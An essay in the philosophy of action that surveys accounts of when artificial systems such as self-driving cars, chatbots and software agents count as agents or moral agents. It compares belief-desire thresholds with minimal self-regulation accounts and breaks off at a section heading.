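# When an artificial system is an agent, and when it is a moral agent

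## Acting, and answering for what one does

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. A moral agent is an agent that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. An ordinary adult human being is both, and Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model. Under that model it seldom matters which of the two a writer means, but the distinction matters a good deal for machines. Engineers routinely use the word "agent" for cars that steer themselves and programs that carry out errands on a computer, which leaves open whether any of them acts and, separately, whether any of them could deserve blame.

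If a car on autopilot brakes too late and hits a pedestrian, we can ask whether the car did something or whether events merely took place in it, as when a tyre bursts. We can also ask whether the car can be blamed. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) discuss a similar case, an accident in a Tesla on autopilot. They argue that someone who thinks the driver was the only agent will describe the responsibilities differently from someone who thinks the car was an agent too. They add that the car could be an agent without being a moral agent, because the software may have made decisions even if it makes no sense to praise or blame it. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) concerns a 2019 collision in Key Largo, Florida, that killed a 22-year-old woman. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards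 $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and so assigned no responsibility to the car itself.

### Behaviour and action

A person's arm can go up because they raise it or because somebody tickles them in their sleep. The movement may be the same, but the person does something only in the first case. Behaviour covers both cases, and action is the part of behaviour that counts as a person's or system's own doing.

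Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a simple answer common in the early modern period was a desire or an act of will. A modern version appeals to intentions. Some philosophers deny that an action is a movement plus some further ingredient, so they do not expect anything to be left over.

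The verb "act" also has looser uses. Fire acts on the log that it burns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that in this sense agency is virtually everywhere, because whatever causes a change acts on something. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a stronger sense than fire does. People making a phone call or protesting against an injustice do something different again, because they act intentionally and, on a view that goes back at least to Plato and Aristotle, exercise reason in doing so. In the debate about machines, nobody doubts that a braking car acts in the sense that fire does, but the claim that it acts in any stronger sense needs defending.

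Philosophers sometimes call the bare capacity to act "agency simpliciter", from the Latin for "simply". The phrase implies nothing about moral standing or responsibility.

### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

*On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) introduces the subject with an example in which something called Tommy destroys Marvin's house. What we say about this depends on what Tommy is. If Tommy is a gust of wind, the house fell to bad luck. If Tommy is a giraffe, an animal knocked it down, but it would be odd to say that the giraffe wronged Marvin. Only if Tommy is a human being do we ask whether Tommy did wrong and ought to answer for it.

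Philosophers disagree about what exactly the human Tommy has that the giraffe lacks. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) gives several definitions of a moral agent: a being that others expect to meet the demands of morality, a being that can act competently in moral matters, and a being that is accountable. A being can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. For example, a person might understand a moral question well and still not be answerable for a particular deed. Semler settles on the demanding sense given at the outset, in which a moral agent is a genuine source of moral action, roughly an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions.

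A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, whether or not it can do wrong. Semler describes patients as recipients and moral agents as actors. Immanuel Kant held that only moral agents have a claim to respect for their own sake. The animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan disagreed. The National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011) reproduces his position that beings without the capacities for moral agency can have the same right to respectful treatment as beings with them. The distinction between patients and agents does not depend on the whole of Regan's theory. Someone who kicks a dog for fun wrongs the dog, but a dog that bites the postman has not done wrong in the same sense, even though it has hurt someone.

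Kenneth Einar Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, treats it as fairly uncontroversial that only an agent can be a moral agent and that the two are different. People and dogs perform acts; a tree grows leaves, but growing them is not an act. Coeckelbergh (2009) draws a similar line in describing what he calls the standard account, on which a cat can be an agent but a plant cannot, and agency need not involve freedom or rationality. Toddlers act, Semler writes, but they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. It is less clear whether newborns act at all, but they fit the rule either way, since it allows both for agents that are not moral agents and for beings that are neither.

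Most writers assume that every moral agent is an agent. If they are right, showing that the car is not an agent also shows that it is not a moral agent. But an agent need not be a moral agent, so proof that the car acted does not settle whether it can be blamed, nor does proof that it cannot be blamed settle whether it acted. Symons and Abumusab complain that some of the literature does not keep the two questions separate.

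The inference is valid only if "agent" means the same thing throughout. Semler thinks that moral agents probably need at least the modest sort of agency that some theorists attribute to bacteria, but that moral agency also requires the capacity for intentional action. If Semler is right, a machine without that capacity is not a moral agent, but it might still be an agent in the modest sense.

### Threshold accounts

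Defining an agent as something with the capacity to act does not help much in deciding whether a car is an agent, because the doubt was whether the car has that capacity. A threshold account is meant to be more helpful. It has the form "x is an agent if and only if x meets conditions C₁ to Cₙ". Each condition is necessary and together they are sufficient, so a thing is an agent if it meets all of them and is not an agent if it fails any. On such an account, agency does not come in degrees. Symons and Abumusab, who prefer to speak of kinds and degrees of agency, report that analytic philosophers have been looking for such conditions since the 1950s.

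Himma's account, as quoted, counts something as an agent if it can have intentional states that directly cause a performance. An intentional state is a mental state that is about something. For example, a belief that Switzerland is a country is about Switzerland, and a desire for a marker pen is about the pen. Intending to do something is only one kind of intentional state.

Other authors bring in consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to see a square or touch a hot stove. Sentience, in the narrower use that Semler notes, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain of a burned hand. Merely seeing a square may not involve sentience in this sense. Some writers use the two terms interchangeably, so a claim about pain can be mistaken for a claim about all experience.

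Critics can attack a threshold account of agency with two kinds of counterexample. The first is something that is plainly an agent but fails one of the conditions, which shows that the condition is not necessary. For example, a dog fetching a stick is a counterexample to the claim that all agents use language, unless the claim's defender is prepared to deny that dogs act. The second is something that is plainly not an agent but meets every condition, which shows that the conditions are not sufficient. If changing one's surroundings were enough for agency, a fire would be an agent. Both kinds rely on judgements that people hold before they consider any theory, so the dog example will not persuade someone who doesn't already think that dogs act.

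### What engineers call an agent

Computer scientists use the word "agent" far more freely. Poole and Mackworth (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook, define an agent as "something that acts in an environment" and list worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, robots, humans, companies and countries as examples. The first edition's section on *Agents* also included the wind, gravity and a lamp. Poole and Mackworth call agents with preferences "purposive" and group the rest together as "nature".

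*Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth (2023, third edition), describes a thermostat as having preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room at a pleasant temperature, though it arguably does not know that these are its preferences. Often the preferences are the designer's. Whether to treat something as purposive is a modelling assumption that may suit one application and not another. A programmer might model a drug-sniffing dog as purposive and another dog as part of the environment, even if the dogs themselves do not differ. Poole and Mackworth are describing a modeller's choice, which is a separate matter from the philosophical question of whether dogs act.

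The other usual point of reference is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. Its opening section, *What Is AI?*, gives an equally thin definition of an agent as just something that acts. But every computer program does something, so Russell and Norvig also expect a computer agent to operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over a prolonged period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. A system is autonomous in their sense to the extent that it relies on what it perceives and learns rather than on what its designer built in, which has little to do with self-government in the moral sense. They illustrate the danger of built-in assumptions with the dung beetle, which goes through the motions of plugging its nest even if someone takes away the ball of dung it was about to use.

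Russell and Norvig's chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They treat the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents, so they would not take the list of expectations above as a higher threshold for agency than Poole and Mackworth's. A pocket calculator can be viewed as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone enters "2 + 2 =", but they think this description teaches us hardly anything about calculators. It would therefore be unfair to object that their definition includes the calculator.

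Some engineers did want a dividing line. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected about a dozen definitions and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind. They noticed that Russell and Norvig's definition makes every program an agent if any input counts as sensing and any output as acting. They proposed instead that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and can thereby affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A spell checker that corrects mistakes as a person types might pass. A thermostat and a bacterium both qualify, which Franklin and Graesser accepted, conceding that the definition must fail around the edges. The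 definition depends heavily on the phrase "its own agenda", and they counted a goal as the system's own even when a designer put it there, which a philosopher might well dispute.

People still mix the two vocabularies. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, Facal (2026) warns of "conceptual slippage," in which people hear "agent" in its technical sense and then speak of a machine's choices, or even its intentions.

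### The test cases

Much of the argument over agency relies on a small set of examples, eight of which pose some difficulty for most accounts. A thermostat only senses the temperature and switches a heater on or off. A bacterium is not much more versatile, but it is alive and sustains itself through its own metabolism. Anyone who wants to treat the two differently has to explain why those facts should matter. The dog is the familiar example of an animal that seems to act but that nobody puts on trial.

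A company makes decisions through procedures that organise the people in it, and Poole and Mackworth's slides for the 2023 edition of their textbook list Microsoft and Real Madrid among their examples of agents. Semler points out that a company is not conscious as a group, though its members are, so it is debatable whether its agency derives from theirs.

In an anti-lock brake, sensors send the speed of each wheel to a control module. When the module detects that a wheel is about to lock, it signals a hydraulic modulator, which rapidly applies and releases the brake pressure on that wheel to prevent a skid. This happens too fast for the driver to be conscious of it, so Symons and Abumusab conclude that the driver cannot be morally responsible for what the module does. The self-driving car of the opening example also has anti-lock brakes, but it handles a far wider range of situations, from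 an empty highway to a crowded street where an ambulance needs to get past. If the car acts, it is unclear whether its brakes act too. Franklin and Graesser allow agents to have other agents as parts.

The remaining two run on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. A chatbot holds conversations by producing replies for someone to read. Symons and Abumusab describe one that imitates the influencer Caryn Marjorie and was sold to her followers as a "virtual girlfriend" at a dollar a minute; it had about a thousand customers by May 2023. A software agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with tools and memory, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. (Poole and Mackworth use the term more broadly, for any program that acts in a purely computational environment.) The software agent also edits files and sends commands to other programs,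 and the results become part of its next input.

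## Setting the threshold high: belief, desire and intention

A software agent that edits a file and a thermostat that switches on a heater both change something. On the account most philosophers of action start from, neither of them acts unless it has beliefs and desires that cause what it does.

### Reasons as causes

The account goes back to two works. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe proposed that we do something intentionally when the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for our reason, applies to it. Someone working a pump can usually give a reason, whereas someone who sneezes can give only a cause, such as dust. Donald Davidson, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), added that the reason is also a cause of what the person does, which was not Anscombe's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Anscombe did not use the word "agency"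 in her main work on action, and Davidson used it only occasionally, always assuming that agency is essentially intentional action.

*Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) describes Davidson's view that a reason consists of a belief and a "pro attitude", his term for desires, inclinations, urges and the like. Someone who flips a switch wants light in the room and believes that flipping the switch will produce it. This belief and desire make the action intelligible because they show what the person saw in it. But people can have a reason for doing something and do it for a different reason. Suppose the person at the switch would also like to annoy a neighbour whose bedroom faces the window. Either desire would make sense of flipping the switch. If the person acted on only one of them, Davidson would say that only that one caused the movement.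 In his early work he took an intention to be nothing more than beliefs and desires, but he later treated it as a state in its own right.

The account also covers things people do by accident. Someone who flips the switch may alert a burglar without knowing that anyone is there. Davidson counts this as something the person did, because alerting the burglar was the same event as flipping the switch, and the person flipped the switch intentionally. If a driver accidentally hits a pedestrian while intentionally steering or braking, hitting the pedestrian is also something the driver did.

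However, a movement is not an action just because the right belief and desire caused it. Davidson himself gave the best-known example in a 1973 essay. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands shake and the rope slips. His belief and desire caused the movement they would have justified, but he did not drop the other man intentionally. For the movement to be an action, they have to cause it "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. Later philosophers have often required that the mental state guide the movement as it unfolds. The same difficulty can arise for a machine. Suppose a car's computer works out that the car should stop, and the calculation draws so much power that the motor cuts out. The car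 stops because of a state that represented stopping as the thing to do, but this looks like a breakdown rather than an action.

### Does an agent have to be conscious?

Himma (2009) turns this account of actions into a threshold for agents by defining an agent as something that can have intentional states that directly cause a performance. The word "can" matters because a sleeping dog is still an agent. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to program ethics into machines, rewords the definition so that the states must be "capable of performing actions". That wording is worse because it defines an agent in terms of action and seems to make the states, rather than the agent, do the acting.

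Himma counts dogs as agents even though he thinks that only people can deliberate on reasons, so his threshold is high but does not require much intellect. It also does not exclude machines by definition. Coeckelbergh (2009) reports in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* that Himma, in an earlier version of his paper, allowed that a highly sophisticated computer could be an agent if it had intentional states that led to performances.

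Himma also argues that each of the elements of moral agency presupposes consciousness. Since being an agent is one of those elements, this commits him to a claim about agency itself. We can reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Something is an agent only if it can have intentional states that directly cause what it does.
2. Only a being capable of felt experience can have such states.
3. Therefore, only a being capable of felt experience can be an agent.

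The argument is valid and premise 1 just states the high threshold, so the weak point is premise 2. Himma's case for the importance of consciousness appeals to accountability, since it makes no sense to praise or punish something that cannot feel pride or shame. That may well be true, but it is a point about answering for what one does. A dog's belief that there is food in the kitchen can send it there whether or not anyone could shame the dog. The contrast between dogs and trees does not help premise 2 either. Dogs presumably have both beliefs and feelings and trees have neither, so we cannot learn from the contrast which of the two makes the dog an agent.

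Lynne Rudder Baker argued for a similar conclusion on different grounds. *Baker's Argument*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, gives her three premises: an agent must be able to form intentions, forming intentions takes an irreducible first-person perspective, and machines necessarily lack one. *Machine Intentions* explains that she ties intention to the first person because she follows a model on which to intend something is to be disposed to "endorsingly" think a thought such as "I shall do A", and nobody can think that thought without thinking of themselves as themselves.

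Baker's argument gives a reason for linking agency to a point of view, which Himma's remarks about pride and shame do not. But if a dog cannot think "I shall bury this bone", then on Baker's premises it is not an agent, and Himma's definition was meant to include it. It is also unclear whether a first-person perspective must involve feeling. A robot might represent its own position in a way that directly affects its movements, while representing the positions of other robots only as facts about the room. Baker would presumably deny that this is an irreducible first-person perspective, but she would then need to explain what is missing.

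### Which animals pass?

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) report that Danielle Swanepoel (2021) takes agents to be entities that can do things with intent, which requires mental states like beliefs and desires. They object that this threshold also excludes most animals, as well as artificial systems, and they blame philosophers' habit of modelling all agency on human agency. In their view, it can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. A theory that counts neither as an exercise of agency misses this difference.

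As van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe them, Swanepoel's conditions are very close to Himma's, yet Himma thinks that dogs satisfy his. The disagreement must therefore be about what it takes to have a belief or a desire. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) distinguishes intentional agents, which pursue goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions, from reflective agents, which can also form attitudes towards those states, for example by endorsing one of their own desires. Few animals are likely to be reflective agents. But if a cat can believe that the glass is near the edge without thinking about its own beliefs, the objection fails against the less demanding condition. It succeeds only against someone who holds that belief itself requires language or self-reflection.

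### Belief without feeling

Semler accepts that the kind of agency that matters for moral agency involves beliefs, desires and intentions, but denies that any of these has to involve felt experience. People often drive without being aware of each press of the brake, and we usually still regard the braking as their action. Semler also gives the example of Kaitlyn, who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country. She need not be thinking about this belief, and there is nothing it is like for her to hold it. The leading theories of belief also define it without reference to feeling. According to one, a belief is an internal representation of a proposition. According to another, it is a state with the right causal connections to perception, behaviour and other states. According to a third, to have a belief is to show the right patterns of behaviour.

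Desire is harder, since wanting something often does feel like something. Semler replies that the most popular theory defines desire by its role, which is to combine with belief to produce action. The rival view ties desire to pleasure, but if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the two are distinct. In Semler's example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and she need not feel anything when she wants it. She wants to write because she wants to share what she knows, and that desire may be too abstract to have a feeling of its own. Intention is simpler. Raising an arm may feel like something because the arm is heavy, but the heaviness is not part of the intention. If intending to do something means having a plan to do it, intention has more to do with working out means to an end than with feeling.

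Experimental evidence suggests that unconscious vision controls some of what people do. In *The Case for Zombie Agency*, Wu argues that such "zombie" action exists but concludes that the evidence supports only a minimal amount of it. But the people in these experiments are conscious, as are Kaitlyn and Thea. John Searle held that an unconscious state is a mental state only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. On that view, we can't use Kaitlyn's unnoticed belief about Switzerland to draw conclusions about a machine that could never be conscious of anything.

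The theories of belief and desire support Semler's argument more than the examples do. If a state counts as a belief because of its role, and that role does not include any feeling, then a machine could have beliefs. The role is still demanding. Semler assumes that a moral agent needs "access consciousness", which means that the contents of its states are available to other systems such as memory and reasoning. A machine might have access consciousness without felt experience.

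### Dennett's intentional stance

Semler's reply leaves open how to tell which machines have states with the right role. Daniel Dennett approached this problem by looking at how we predict behaviour. We can predict what a falling stone will do from the laws of physics, which is the physical stance. It is easier to predict what an alarm clock will do by assuming that it will work as its maker designed it to, which is the design stance. Neither approach is practical for someone playing chess against a computer. The player does better to assume that the machine wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will choose a good move based on both. This is the intentional stance. For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system, and there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs.

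Dennett therefore keeps the requirement that agents have beliefs and desires but makes it much easier for a machine to meet. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he holds that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but that how well the intentional stance works for a given observer is an objective fact. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) adopts the stance for AI systems partly to avoid the dispute over whether they really have mental states, and counts a system as an agent to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having such states. This is convenient for researchers, but it makes agency a matter of degree instead of setting a threshold.

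The main complaint is that a system may not have the beliefs we can read into it. A map represents a city only because people made it and use it to do so. Longin calls this external intentionality and argues that Davidson's account requires internal intentionality, which arises from the system itself. He concluded in 2020 that no existing AI system had it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) illustrates the difference by comparing errors. A person who believes there is a dog in front of them when there is none is mistaken about the world, whereas we would say that a measuring device that gives an incorrect reading is malfunctioning.

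The contrast works well for a broken thermometer, but it is less clear how it applies to a language model that gives a false answer while every part of it runs as its engineers intended. "Malfunction" seems the wrong word, because nothing has broken. The claim that the answer is false only for the person reading it would need a separate argument, because the thermometer example doesn't support it in this case.

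### List on companies and AI systems

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List tries to keep Dennett's test without making agency depend on the observer. An intentional agent, on his account, must have states that represent how things are and states that represent how it would like things to be, and it must be able to act on its environment on the basis of both. For example, I go to the kitchen because I believe there is tea there and I want some. These conditions don't require a body, a brain or felt experience.

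List argues that some companies are agents because of how we explain their behaviour. Economists explain what firms do by assuming that they pursue profit based on their beliefs about market conditions, and students of international relations model states in much the same way. If we cannot make sense of an organisation's behaviour without treating it as an agent, List argues, we have a provisional reason to think that it really is one, just as the need for gravity in physics is a reason to think that gravity is real. The argument does not apply to pedestrians on a street, because treating them as a single agent explains nothing more. It also does not apply to workers on strike, who act together but are still individually the agents of what they do. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes List's theory as the most systematic recent account of group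 agency.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, extends the reasoning to machines. Dennett sometimes defines agency as the success of the intentional stance, whereas List treats that success as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive and not the ability itself. List also answers the objection that a machine is only running an algorithm. A person is a biophysical system, yet it can still be true that she voted for a party because she liked its policies. Similarly, a correct description of a machine's calculations does not rule out a description in terms of goals.

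It is debatable how high this threshold is. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that many AI systems seem to meet the three conditions immediately, and that List and his co-author Philip Pettit used a simple robot as their own example. A robot arm controlled by a neural network has internal states that depict the scene, a task such as moving a bowl to the sink, and the means to move the bowl. Even a thermostat may meet the conditions if they are read literally, because part of it varies with the temperature, its setting specifies a target, and it switches the heater to reach that target.

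List avoids this result by requiring the agential explanation to be clearly better than the alternatives. A thermostat is easy to explain as a mechanism. List argues that a chess computer can also be explained as a function that takes each position on the board to a next position, so we don't need to regard it as making choices. I find the thermostat example more convincing. Nobody could write out the chess function for every position, and List concedes in a footnote that if we have to mention the program's objective to define the function, our explanation may still involve the idea of choice. The argument also has a gap on the evidential reading. If the need for an agential explanation is only evidence of agency, the lack of that need doesn't show that agency is absent.

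### What the high threshold gets right and wrong

The best argument for a high threshold is that it explains the difference between an action and a reflex. According to List, an action is caused by a mental state that meets two conditions. Without that state, the person would not have performed the action, and with it, they would also have performed the action in other, similar circumstances. A committee member who raises an arm to vote yes would have kept it down without the intention to vote yes. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks regardless of what the patient intends. The threshold also excludes objects that influence us without acting. Coeckelbergh's example is a speed bump, which slows drivers down but has no mental states, since the intention to slow them down belonged to whoever had it installed.

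Longin objects that most of our daily actions are automatic, and that we credit children with actions even when they seem to lack the required mental states. The first objection works only if the mental states have to be conscious. If Semler is right, a driver who brakes without noticing still brakes because of a belief about the car in front and a desire not to hit it. Young children and simple animals are more of a problem. Pacherie observes that starting from intentional agency makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. We can say that a creature without beliefs does not act intentionally, but the account doesn't explain how such a creature differs from a stone.

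The dog is an agent by both Himma's definition and List's, and is ruled out only if agents need first-person thoughts or something equally demanding. The company is an agent by List's definition. It is ruled out if premise 2 is true, unless its members' experiences somehow count as its own.

Anti-lock brakes are a poor candidate for having beliefs. An engineer can explain everything the control module does in terms of wheel speeds and a rule for releasing pressure, and calling the state that triggers the release a belief would add nothing to the explanation. That state also has only one use, much like the nerve signal in a knee jerk. The same is true of a thermostat, although Dennett was willing to describe it as a very simple believer.

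A self-driving car is a better candidate. Suppose it brakes too late to avoid hitting a pedestrian because its software classified the pedestrian as a shadow. We can explain the delay by what the car represented and what it was trying to do, and predict that it would have braked earlier if it had classified the pedestrian correctly. If a brake line had burst instead, no state of the software would explain the collision, and we would have no reason to call it the car's action. List thinks a system can be an agent while it carries out a task and dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal, so it matters little to him that the car goes nowhere until a passenger chooses a destination. Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, prefers to say that the car acts only in collaboration with the people who start and supervise it.

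The evidence that the chatbot has beliefs is stronger than the evidence that it has desires. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots" because they produce text that fits the statistical patterns of their training data. A model may also give inconsistent answers to different users. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's reply that accurate beliefs might be useful for predicting text, so a model could acquire them even though nobody trained it to. He also cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found representations of places and dates inside language models, including individual neurons that encoded coordinates. These representations held up when the prompts changed. The study supports List's first condition, but it does not show that the chatbot wants anything. A "virtual girlfriend" telling a customer she misses him is poor evidence of a desire,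 because the chatbot would produce the same sentence if it were only imitating someone.

The software agent is easier to credit with a goal. If a user asks it to repair a program, it may read an error message, change one function, run the program again and then try a different file. The natural explanation is that it was trying to get the program to work and believed the fault was in that function. A description of the billions of calculations involved would not much help anyone who wanted to know why it changed that function and not another. People who hold that an agent's mental states must originate within it object that the user supplied the goal, but employees also get many of their goals from someone else. On List's approach, the software agent therefore has a good claim to be an agent. If premise 2 is true, however, it must be conscious to be one.

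The bacterium has a much weaker claim. It swims towards sugar because receptors on its surface affect how its flagella turn, and biologists can explain this without mentioning beliefs or desires. It falls below the high threshold along with the thermostat, even though it is alive and needs the sugar to survive.

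## Setting the threshold low: systems that regulate themselves

A bacterium that swims towards sugar may have no beliefs, but it dies if it doesn't find food. Some cognitive scientists think we should look for the simplest kind of agency in organisms like this. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) start from a description they expect nobody to dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They complain that most definitions in robotics and AI, including Franklin and Graesser's, use words like "sensing", "acting" and "goal" without explaining them, so we can't use those definitions to tell whether a given system senses, acts or has goals.

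They turn their description into three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Each is necessary for what they call minimal agency, and the three together are sufficient. They define all three without referring to beliefs, desires or consciousness.

### Individuality

To say that a system acts on its environment, we have to say where the system ends and the environment begins. An observer can draw this line in many places. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer are a "workplace" to the person who works there, but nothing in the objects groups them together. The parts of a clock are physically linked, but Barandiaran and colleagues think that what counts as part of the clock still depends on somebody's interest in telling the time. They say much the same about robots, which we tend to treat as individuals because the parts move around together and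 the designer finds the whole useful.

They argue that not every individual can depend on an observer in this way. Suppose a system is an individual only because an observer treats it as one. The observer must be an individual too, and if its individuality also depended on being observed, we would need a second observer, then a third, and so on forever. Something must therefore mark itself off from its surroundings without an observer. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom they quote, thought that living things do this. He argued that an organism's identity is its own, unlike that of an artifact, which people grant.

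Barandiaran and colleagues need to show that every agent is an individual independently of observers, but their regress argument shows only that some individuals are. The regress could end with human beings, who could then pick out robots as individuals. Excluding robots requires the further premise that nobody can make something an agent by choosing to treat it as one thing. This premise is plausible, because whether a car's braking was an action doesn't depend on whether anybody found it convenient to regard the car as a unit.

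### Interactional asymmetry

Every system exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, but an agent must also be a source of activity, which is surprisingly hard to define.

One suggestion is that a system acts when it supplies the energy for what happens. A cell spends energy when it pumps ions out through its membrane, but not when it drifts in a current. But an agent need not supply most of the energy for what it does. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and only moves its wings slightly to steer, yet gliding to a perch is something the bird does. Supplying the energy is not enough either. The muscles of someone with Parkinson's disease power the tremor in their hand, but the tremor is not an action.

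Another suggestion is to measure how well changes inside a system predict later changes in its environment, and to call the system an agent if its influence is strong enough. Barandiaran and colleagues reply by comparing a person who dives into the sea with a person who falls off a cliff. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents after the first split second, so the measurements would probably miss the difference unless researchers had a large sample of nearly identical cases. The tremor is a problem for this suggestion too, because activity in the patient's nervous system precedes and predicts the movement.

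Their own proposal is that an agent modulates the interaction, which means that it changes some of the conditions under which the interaction takes place. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment and Q the set of conditions that constrain how they affect each other. In a slightly simplified notation, the interaction looks like this:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

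These two equations are symmetrical, since each side's rate of change depends on both. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, which holds only for a limited time T:

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q

Here the system's own state changes some of the conditions, p. The ground supports the diver until the diver's leg muscles contract, a change in S that puts the diver in free fall. The bird also changes how the wind acts on it. The environment does not usually change the conditions in this way, although it can by accident. A system does not have to modulate the interaction all the time, and in an extreme case it might only be able to break it off.

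Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the person building a model often chooses whether to treat something as a condition or as just another variable. This is awkward because they introduced the individuality condition to avoid relying on an observer's choices.

### Normativity

They accept that a person with a tremor meets the first two conditions, because the person is an individual and the movement comes from their own body. But the tremor is not directed at anything, so it can neither succeed nor fail. An agent must regulate what it does by a norm, meaning a standard that it can meet or miss, as when a bird tries to reach its perch. The law of gravity is not a norm in this sense, because a planet cannot fail to follow it.

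For Barandiaran and colleagues, the norm has to come from the way the system itself is organised. When an owner complains that a clock is slow, the standard is the owner's, so it does not count. A bacterium's internal processes will stop if it runs out of nutrients such as sugar or if a poison damages its membrane. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, regardless of what anyone thinks.

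The norms need not be biological, nor must they all come from the individual. People learn many of their norms from others, and Barandiaran and colleagues accept these as long as the individual adopts them, acts on them and is affected by succeeding or failing. They exclude a machine that only optimises a function somebody else has fixed.

Some of their examples meet the individuality and normativity conditions but fail on asymmetry. When a cat pulls her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm, the kitten gets what it needs, but it is the mother who acts. When sugar passes through a cell's membrane by passive osmosis, the cell may benefit without having done anything. The same cell might act a moment later by swimming towards more sugar. A system can therefore be an agent in one interaction with its environment and not in another.

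### The full definition

Barandiaran and colleagues then describe a kind of organisation that would produce all three features. A system S is an agent with respect to a particular interaction with an environment E if and only if:

1. S is an open autonomous system in E, which means that
   - S is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one of the others and enables at least one of the others, so that any of them would tend to run down if we isolated it from the network;
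   - E consists of the outside processes that affect S and that S affects in turn;
   - S needs certain conditions to continue, and these depend on E.
2. S modulates the interaction adaptively, which means that S changes the constraints on the interaction in a way that helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

The network of processes provides the individuality, because it determines what belongs to the system. The norms come from what the network needs to keep going. The asymmetry comes from the second clause.

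The simplest example is a protocell, a chemical system with only the bare essentials of a living cell. Its reactions produce their own catalysts and a membrane, which keeps the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. A protocell that only did this would maintain itself without acting. But if it also pumped ions out through the membrane, and adjusted the pumping according to the concentrations inside, it would meet the definition, because it would be changing its exchange with the surrounding water in a way that prevents it from bursting. A bacterium does something more recognisable as action when it alters the rotation of its flagella to move up a sugar gradient.

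It is less clear whether the definition excludes a candle flame. The flame's heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the vapour burns and produces more heat. The rising hot air also draws in fresh oxygen. In *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024), Tomczyk asks how a bacterium differs from a flame or a hurricane, and reports Howard Pattee's answer that only the bacterium can select between alternatives. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran accepts that a tornado maintains itself and has effects of its own, but does not want to call it a full agent. He observes that large thunderstorms are short-lived and adapt very little.

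The flame might satisfy the second clause if it is read literally, because drawing in oxygen helps to keep the flame burning. Barandiaran and colleagues also write that an agent must compensate when it departs from its norms, which is a better reason for excluding the flame. A bacterium compensates by changing course when the sugar around it becomes scarcer, whereas a flame just shrinks when the wax runs low.

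Tomczyk discusses another objection, from Fred Cummins. If we treat the mother cat and her kitten as a single system, the warming comes from inside that system, and the pair seems to meet all three conditions. The full definition does not clearly rule this out, since the kitten's processes depend on the mother's. Defenders of the definition could require the dependence to be mutual. The pair would then not count as one individual, because the mother would survive without the kitten. Cummins concludes, and Tomczyk agrees, that an agent's boundaries depend partly on the observer's perspective. If they are right, we cannot use the individuality condition to exclude artifacts just because people draw their boundaries.

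### Burge's primitive agency

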